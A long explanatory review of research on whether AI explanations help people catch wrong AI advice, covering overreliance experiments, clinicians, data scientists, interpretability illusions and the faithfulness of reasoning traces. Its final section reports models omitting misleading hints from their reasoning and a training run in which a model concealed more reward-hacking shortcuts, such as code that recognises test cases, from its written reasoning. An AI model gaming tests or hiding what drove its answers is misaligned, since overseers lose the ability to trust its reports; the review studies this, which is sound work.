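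Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, as a possible cause. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model well would have guessed its high price before giving their own estimate. But the harm still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole cause.

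The model's workings were useful to the researchers, who saw from the amounts that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom flat accordingly. But they had time and were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were trying to price a flat.

### The same pattern in newer experiments

Experiments published in 2026 have mostly found little evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues found no sign of this in their used-car study, although adding written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the partial verdicts.

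*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing people the answer first. People answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over these stages. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanation, but the results don't suggest one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models made people more likely to accept a prediction mainly when it was wrong.

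An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they have several effects that cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) found evidence of effects that cancel out in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to classify prices using an AI's predictions, with or without an explanation of how each feature had affected the prediction. They then counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one.

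People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was directly associated with following wrong advice less often. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with following wrong advice more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people took correct advice. They assigned the explanations at random but couldn't assign trust or a sense of responsibility, so the evidence for the steps between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice is correlational.

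### Checking has a cost

The main reply to these discouraging results is that people's reliance on AI depends partly on effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people are not bound to follow AI advice. They say people choose between accepting the advice, checking it, and doing the task alone by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. The choice need not be conscious.

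On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. In many earlier experiments, the explanations didn't make checking much easier. To check an AI's written argument about a passage, people still have to read the passage. To check a calorie estimate that the AI has broken down by ingredient, they have to estimate the calories in each ingredient, which is about as hard as estimating the total for the whole plate.

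Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, using mazes that had four possible exits but only one true one. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the screen also highlighted a path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. On a 10 by 10 grid, where the exit is quick to find, the highlighted path did not affect overreliance. On a 50 by 50 grid, where the exit is hard to find but a coloured line is easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong answers and got more mazes right overall when they saw the path.

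The researchers had predicted a reduction on the 25 by 25 grid as well, but didn't find one. The estimate was in the expected direction but too uncertain to be good evidence of either a reduction or no effect.

The second study showed people the same path as a long list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a highlighted line, so they had to trace it through the maze themselves. People given the list accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and the list seemed to be no better than having no explanation at all.

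Making mistakes easier to spot had the opposite effect. In an exploratory study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. The group was very small, and the color change almost labeled the error for them. Still, the result suggests that people don't accept an AI's answer when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

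In a study with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that overreliance does not come only from a fixed mental habit, which the size of the bonus should have changed little. In a final study, 76 people put a value on different kinds of help. They valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

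Few real decisions look like these mazes. The study used no actual AI, and the researchers gave every wrong explanation a visible fault, such as crossing a wall. An explanation of why a borrower will repay a loan can be wrong without any visible fault.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, makes a related argument but puts more weight on the kind of task. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that telling people truthfully how the model works is neither necessary nor enough to help them decide.

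They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science. Suppose someone wants to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous search, but a finished one serves as a certificate because anyone can check it by looking at each connection once. A path that an AI highlights through a maze works the same way, because a person can check it quickly without having to search for it.

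Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they help people catch a wrong prediction. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable biography that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. An AI might also classify a film review as positive and accurately highlight its opening praise for the special effects, when the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader would discover the mistake only by reading the rest of the review. This variation within a single format may partly explain why Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation.

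Small changes to a question can also make an explanation of little use. One valid path proves that a maze has a way out. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit proves very little, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Even in the simpler case, a path that crosses a wall shows only that the AI's evidence is bad, because there may still be a way out that the AI missed.

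Feature attributions rarely prove an answer right, though they can expose a serious flaw. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung, the reader has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The AI can reach a wrong answer for reasons that look sensible. It can also reach a correct answer for reasons that look silly, which may lead the reader to reject it, and even a reader who accepts it has saved no time. Some questions, such as whether a released prisoner will commit another crime, depend on things nobody knows yet, so no explanation could show whether the AI's answer is right.

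A person who spots a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but gives perfectly checkable explanations. Two people, Avery and Blake, accept its correct answers, reject all its wrong ones, and solve the remaining 90% of cases themselves. Avery, who gets 80% of answers right alone, gets 82% right with the AI. Blake, who gets 50% right alone, gets 55% right with it.

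Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's prediction. In the five tasks where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not outperform both. In the remaining three, two of which came from Bansal and colleagues, they did, but they also did so without the explanations.

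This clean split is somewhat suspect because Fok and Weld made it after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows checking" is partly a matter of judgement. Two of the five successes also used interactive explanations, which may help for other reasons. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers directly changed how much effort checking took and registered most of their predictions in advance.

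### How well this explains the earlier failures

The argument fits the lack of benefit in the older experiments quite well. People took about 17 seconds to judge a beer or book review and about a minute to answer a logic question. Highlighted words can't show what a whole review says, so a careful person has to read it anyway. A well-written argument for one answer to a logic question doesn't rule out the others. Knowing that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom doesn't show what a flat is worth, and the used-car explanations probably didn't show whether a price was fair either.

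Fok and Weld's claim also explains the results with book reviews and birds, if checking can draw on what people already know. In both cases, people could recognise the AI's mistakes without much help. Fok and Weld accept that verification depends on the reader's knowledge. This makes their claim harder to test, because one person may be able to check an explanation that is useless to someone else.

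*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which non-experts made decisions about census records and short biographies with an AI's help. People who saw two similar examples did better overall than people who saw no explanation, but showing which features mattered did not reliably help. Unlike a feature attribution, which is evidence about the model, a similar case with a known answer is evidence about the question itself. The result therefore favours Fok and Weld's view, although two examples are far from proof, and Haag's wider analysis found no general advantage for examples.

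The argument doesn't explain why some explanations do harm. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, people should ignore it and do as well as they would have without it. The written directions in the maze study fit that pattern. But in the beer and logic tasks, explanations made people worse at dealing with the AI's mistakes, and people who saw the price model's workings corrected its biggest errors less. Difficulty of checking can't produce those results without some other influence, such as misplaced trust, distraction, or the persuasiveness of a good argument. The maze directions may have done no harm because a list of left and right turns isn't persuasive.

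An explanation seems able to make an answer both easier to check and more convincing. Most explanations of predictions have done little to make checking easier. The third apartment experiment suggests that people can partly resist the persuasive effect if they have formed their own view beforehand. Other prompts to think before seeing advice can also reduce overreliance.

An agent's answer may need more than one piece of proof. To confirm how much annual passes would save, the family planning its aquarium visits needs the price of the passes and of every ticket they would replace, including the youth ticket. With links to the aquarium's own price list, they could check each figure in a few seconds. The agent could not have linked to a source for a youth price it had guessed, and the family might have noticed the missing link and questioned the price. A complete list of the pages the agent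 visited would look more thorough, but the family would have to search through all of it to discover that the youth price was missing.

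## Do specialists read technical explanations better than other people?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public, with no training in AI and no special knowledge of the task. Many explanation tools are meant for people who have one or the other, such as a data scientist checking a model before release or a doctor reading a scan.

A dermatologist can judge an AI's diagnosis of a rash without knowing anything about neural networks, while an engineer may know exactly how software calculates a feature attribution but be unable to identify the rash. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help by letting people verify an answer, knowledge of the subject should matter more than knowledge of AI. The evidence mostly supports this, but few studies directly compare specialists with other people, and knowing about AI seems to help a little.

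### Data scientists and AI students

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use feature-attribution tools. The tools explained a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had trained the model on 1994 US census data after planting several faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which is a common way to fill in missing values. The model then learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and a chart of the effect of age showed a spike at 38.

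Four of the 11 participants expressed some doubt about the spike at 38. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were three names for the same kind of job. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the task's six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

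Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others distrusted the tools and made little use of them. One of these two lost trust after realising that they didn't know how SHAP calculated its scores.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw SHAP charts, and the rest saw charts of a generalised additive model. This kind of model predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so its charts show how it actually works. People read these charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort.

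But few people in either group understood the charts, even though they worked with machine learning and had received a tutorial. Every chart had an axis showing a score, and only 2% to 6% of participants, depending on the chart, could accurately say what the score meant. About half misunderstood it completely, often taking it for the model's prediction.

For about half the participants, the researchers also rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about it and rated it just as ready for deployment. One wrote that the charts "help you infer reasonable things about the model". Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready.

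Most of those who favoured deployment relied on intuition from earlier projects, such as a feeling that the performance figures looked good. Others invented explanations to fit the chart. One participant saw that the model predicted higher earnings for widowed people and accepted this as correct, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit.

Participants risked nothing by giving a favourable rating, and the model did classify about 90% of its test cases correctly, so the ratings weren't all foolish. But the charts were meant to reveal faults in the data, and test cases drawn from the same data can't reveal them.

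People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. However, Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and the correlations between experience and scepticism were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). There were also plenty of exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about a spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in scrambled charts. Everyone surveyed had some experience, so the study can't show how much better they did than people with none.

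*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports on interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners. Most successfully used an explanation tool to answer questions, but they struggled with background ideas such as prior probability, how likely an outcome is before anyone looks at the particular case.

Training in AI can also make people see value in a display that gives them almost no information. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots took identical actions, but one gave reasons in ordinary English, one only announced what it was doing ("I will stand still"), and one displayed five unlabelled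 numbers, such as 1.32998974.

The numbers were Q-values, which are learned estimates of how much future reward each possible action will bring. The robot takes the action with the highest value. Someone who knows this can predict the next move, but the numbers don't show why the robot values one action over another. Participants had no way to make even that prediction from the numbers, because the researchers didn't say what they were or which action each one belonged to.

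The AI students and the people without AI training both generally preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, yet ranked it as more intelligent. They took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work, and many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, though they admitted they couldn't make sense of them yet. The people without AI training ranked the announcing robot above the one with numbers on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some of them were impressed because the numbers were obscure, and one wrote that they judged the robot intelligent because they couldn't understand its output.

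Across all the rankings, the students' odds of placing the robot with numbers higher were about twice those of the other group. But the two groups' rankings of that robot on intelligence alone did not differ significantly, so the study gives stronger evidence that the robot impressed both groups than that it impressed the students more. A few students worked out that the robot would choose the action with the highest number, but this didn't help them compare the robots, which all used the same algorithm. The participants ranked fictional robots and never had to decide whether to accept an answer.

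### Clinicians

Clinicians usually know little about how an AI model works but a great deal about the question it is answering. In Fok and Weld's example, a diagnosis of lung cancer is based on something outside the lung, and a doctor would know enough to see that this evidence is irrelevant.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested almost exactly this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

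Each participant assessed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model with a systematic bias made them for the other three. About half the participants also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased model, the image pointed to something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice the problem and stop relying on the model.

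Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy with each version of the AI was as follows.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate, mainly because they diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. Showing them which parts of the image the model relied on recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy they had lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2 points, and even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss.

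The images don't seem to have made clinicians more gullible, whereas the explanations of beer reviews and flat prices did have that effect on other readers. Accuracy was a point or two higher with the images, whichever model people used. Perhaps most participants barely looked at the images, or they may have noticed the highlighted bone without realising what it implied. Any clinician knows that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but to use the image they also had to know that a highlight in the wrong place is a reason to discard the prediction. The maze experiments didn't require any knowledge of AI, because anyone can see that a path can't go through a wall.

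The study took place online, and the participants were younger than average. They also weren't specialists in reading images, who might have understood the explanations better. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists, when asked for their opinion, complained that the highlights on scans were too broad and often in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. But someone who fully distrusts a model will also reject its correct diagnoses.

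Clinicians' opinions of AI advice are a poor guide to how they will act on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

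Knowing the subject seems to protect people from wrong advice, apart from any effect of the explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues, who gave members of the public and primary care physicians several kinds of explanation for AI diagnoses of skin conditions. The public were more inclined to follow the AI regardless, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. Another study, summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. The experts may already have been able to judge the answers themselves.

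Specialists can still make mistakes when an explanation offers real evidence on their own subject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their training. Each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from the AI system CORA, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

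The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Citations were also a useful clue to whether CORA was right. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who checked found at least one supporting source, compared with 66% of the others.

The trouble came when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw no supporting source |
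|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When physicians saw no support for the answer, they were 26 percentage points more likely to change their minds in the cases where they should have than in the cases where they shouldn't have. When they saw support, the gap was 12 points. Seeing a source that appeared to back the answer made them more willing to accept it but, by this measure, worse at telling whether they should.

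This finding rests on only 48 cases in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong. The researchers also didn't control which sources looked supportive, so a physician who found CORA's answer convincing for some other reason may have read the sources more generously. Everyone saw citations, so the study doesn't show whether physicians would have done better or worse with the answer alone.

These physicians needed a way to check whether a source supported the answer for the patient in question. For example, a guideline can recommend a treatment for rosacea in general that is wrong for this patient's type of rosacea. Noticing the mismatch takes careful reading as well as expertise.

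### Interpretability researchers

Some of the best evidence that experts misread explanations comes from interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI models. An early example concerns saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. If the classifier labels an image "bird" and the map traces the bird's outline, the map looks right.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's learned settings with random numbers, one layer at a time, and redrew the map after each step. Because this removes what the model has learned, a map that explains the model should change a great deal. They also trained models on images with shuffled labels, which the models could fit only by memorising them, and compared the resulting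 maps with those from models trained on the correct labels.

Two widely used methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same picture no matter how much of the model the researchers had randomised. A simpler method, which uses the gradient, did produce different pictures. The gradient measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, and their maps were harder to judge by eye. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero, so the result there is zero whatever the model has learned, and the shape of the digit stays visible. Similarly, the outline of a bird remained visible in these maps after the researchers had randomised several layers, even though the record of which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer matched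 the original at all.

An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any AI model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Someone who sees a bird in such a map may have learned only that there is a bird in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues did not test readers, but they warned that an analyst could easily accept maps from a model trained on shuffled labels as genuine.

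*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of these tests depend on the images used. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object for a trained model and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights. The method is therefore more useful than the original result suggested. But a person looking at a single map of an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether it reflects the model or only the photograph.

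Language models have produced a similar illusion. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They call each number a neuron. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run thousands of sentences through the model, pick out those that give the neuron its highest values, and look for a theme.

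The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed by source. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have had good reason to conclude that the neuron responded to songs.

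To see how common this was, the researchers examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how the software had chosen each set. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random combination of neurons, and some were picked at random.

| How the software chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both readers found a theme |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a single neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
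| Top ten for a random combination of neurons | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Picked at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The readers rarely agreed on a theme in the random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining themes. But random combinations of neurons seemed just as meaningful as single neurons, so finding a theme was no evidence that a neuron stood for a particular concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the top ten sentences for almost any neuron or combination tend to resemble one another, and each collection of text covers only a narrow part of the language. The readers' habits also affected the results, since one reported about one theme for every two sets, while another reported more than three. Some patterns did hold across all four collections, so neurons can have a stable meaning, but checking for one requires more than one collection.

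Researchers now often study features instead of neurons. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that a separate tool, called a sparse autoencoder, has identified. One model can have from 100,000 to 10 million features, so language models write the labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes a short description, which becomes the label. Another model then uses the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the label scores well if the predictions are right.

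Testing a label on new text is better than looking for a theme, but a good score can still mislead. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found similar scores when the underlying language model contained only random numbers, much as some saliency maps had barely changed. It adds that a label can describe a feature correctly but fit many others equally well, so it doesn't identify the one the researcher is looking at.

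A label can also hide exceptions, as *DECODE* (2026) explains. Suppose a feature responds to the names of cities but not to Paris, because another feature responds to Paris instead. The label "names of cities" would look right in almost every test, but a researcher who used the feature to detect when the model was processing a city's name would miss Paris every time. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automatically generated labels only as hypotheses.

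These findings describe the labels and don't measure how often researchers draw wrong conclusions from them. But researchers have less to check a label against than dermatologists have for a diagnosis, because dermatologists can examine the patient, while nobody knows in advance what a feature should mean.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes dropping the written label from the test. It defines a feature as interpretable if a person can understand its meaning well enough to tell text that activates it from text that doesn't. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions and thought neuron 221 was about songs would fail such a test if it included text from Wikipedia.

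## Can readers tell from written reasoning how a model reached its answer?

Reading a saliency map takes some training, but almost anyone can read a reasoning trace. A model solving a school maths problem may restate the question, try a calculation, write "wait" and start again. The trace reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers take it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### What the text is for

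Models write reasoning traces because doing so makes their answers more accurate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each one. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result later.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helped them carry on, perhaps in abbreviations, and much of their thinking would never reach the board, so an onlooker could easily misread what they wrote.

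The researchers also imagine a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 using a formula that needs all the earlier numbers to find the next. The program can't reach 42 without the other five, but the list doesn't show the formula. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. Its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, which would be just as useful to the program but would mislead a reader. These examples show that text can help a model without explaining what the model did, but they don't show that real models write in a private code.

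Training often does little to make a model's written reasoning explain its answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Software checks the model's final answer, but typically nothing checks the steps before it, and training makes the model more likely to produce text that ends in a correct answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early model, R1-Zero, this way, and its reasoning mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added more training to make the reasoning of the released model, R1, easier to read.

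### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers can plant an influence on a model's answer and then check whether the trace mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor had chosen option A. If a model picked the wrong answer only when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it.

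*Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the study, reports that in those cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. It adds the caveat that a model can copy a hinted answer without doing any reasoning.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a small Qwen model. They stopped each reasoning trace after every step, had the model finish it 50 times from that point, and measured the share of completions that reached the original answer. They called a step consequential if it clearly shifted that share by more than ten percentage points.

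The model read 100 stories and judged whether the narrator had behaved badly. Its responses contained at least one consequential step 58% of the time without a hint, but only 15% of the time with a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

Newer models may be more open about hints, at least in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models with downloadable weights followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In 11.8%, the model acknowledged the hint in neither place. Looking for related words is a generous test, because a trace can mention the hint and then give another reason for the answer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

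*Lie to Me* (2026) found a gap of 50 percentage points between models in how often they acknowledged hints. It also cites an argument that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, for instance if the hint's influence shows indirectly.

Training can make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

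The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model didn't mention 11.2% of its shortcuts in its reasoning at the start of the run, and 36.4% at the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were about 46 unmentioned shortcuts at the end for every 11 at the start.

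Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often Google's products do this. But readers usually can't know whether a model's training included a similar penalty.

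### Which sentences made a difference?

A trace can also mislead readers about which of its sentences mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, who also contributed to the whiteboard comparison, tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) by asking people to identify which earlier sentence had influenced a later one.

The researchers tested whether one sentence influenced a later one by deleting the earlier sentence, keeping everything else up to the later one, and having the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one. The model always chose the most likely next token, so random variation couldn't account for a change. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers discarded the borderline cases. They checked 200 of the sentences by hand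 and agreed with all the ratings.

The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which each solved 15 school maths problems. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The question is how long the whole thing takes. The trace restates the problem and later stops to ask whether Carla loses the progress she had made. Readers had to choose which of these four earlier sentences had led the model to ask that:

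- a remark about working out how long the download takes
- a restatement of the interruption, including the need to start again
- a remark about calculating the total time with the interruption
- "First, let me break down the problem into parts."

The correct answer is "First, let me break down the problem into parts," but at least half of the readers chose the restatement, which seems the obvious choice because it mentions starting again. Without the correct sentence, the model wrote "Let me break it down step by step" and turned to how much Carla had downloaded before the restart. Deleting the restatement made no such difference, probably because the original question, which also mentions the restart, was still in the model's input.

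Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions asking which of four sentences in a model's reasoning had influenced a later sentence. The other three had made no difference. Participants also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the influential one, and the best performers earned a bonus. Participants were right about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People who had a background in science or technology, or who used AI more often, did no better than others. Taking longer over a question didn't help either.

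People often agreed on the wrong sentence. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, and it was right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Across all 50 questions, the most popular answer was right on 20, which is also 40%. Someone guessing would get 20 or more right only about once in 70 attempts, so the group had some ability to identify the right sentence. Levy and colleagues' description of this consensus as a shared illusion is therefore a little too strong.

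Participants also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%). The Qwen-3 score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that its traces drew people towards sentences that made no difference. However, there were only about 25 questions for each model, so the particular questions may explain part of the gap.

### Does deleting a sentence test the reasoning?

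This test doesn't show whether deleting a sentence would change the final answer, because the researchers regenerated only one sentence each time. A deletion could change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem. In Carla's problem, the model replaced the deleted sentence with one that meant much the same. It might have got to the lost progress a little later and still reached the correct total of 160 minutes.

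Other examples from the study give the objection some support, though one of them points the other way.

| Original sentence | Sentence deleted | How the new sentence began |
|---|---|---|
| "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25" |
| "Let me write that down step by step." | How to calculate the profit on two investments | "So for the jewelry: the initial investment is" |
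| "Wait, is that right?" | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be" |

In the first example, one version divides and the other multiplies, but both reach 4. In the second, the model starts the calculation without announcing it. Neither change affects the substance of the reasoning. In the third, however, the model had just worked out that 16 glasses cost $64. It stopped to question that total when the trace began with "Okay, let's see", but went on to state it when those words were absent. Pausing to check is a difference in how the model works, and no reader could be expected to trace it to such an empty phrase.

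The test can also miss sentences that the model did use. If a fact appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing because the model can still use the other. People who chose the restatement of Carla's problem may therefore have been right that the model used it, since the fact that the download starts again had to come from somewhere. The 29% shows that people are poor at predicting how a trace would change without a given sentence, but not that they misunderstand the trace's argument.

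A better test would measure how the written reasoning affects the final answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) does this by making small random changes to the numbers in a step, and it calls steps with little effect on the answer "decorative". The method that Du and colleagues used on the stories, and also on maths problems, measures the effect on the answer too.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible mistake that look equally important but had different effects on its answer. In the first, it suggested that the error might be in how it had set up the problem, which did not change its chance of reaching its eventual answer. Much later, it suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

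Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps for one small model. Du and colleagues asked other AI models to find these steps from the text, and even the best scored far below the maximum achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half that maximum when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. This difference may be partly because the model often seemed to make up its wrong answers in the final step.

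This method can also count a necessary calculation as unimportant. If the model would almost certainly have made the calculation anyway, writing it down doesn't change the chance of the final answer. Du and colleagues also used AI models as judges instead of testing human readers. Levy and colleagues did test human readers, but looked only at the next sentence, not the final answer. A study that tested human readers and looked at the final answer would settle more than either one.

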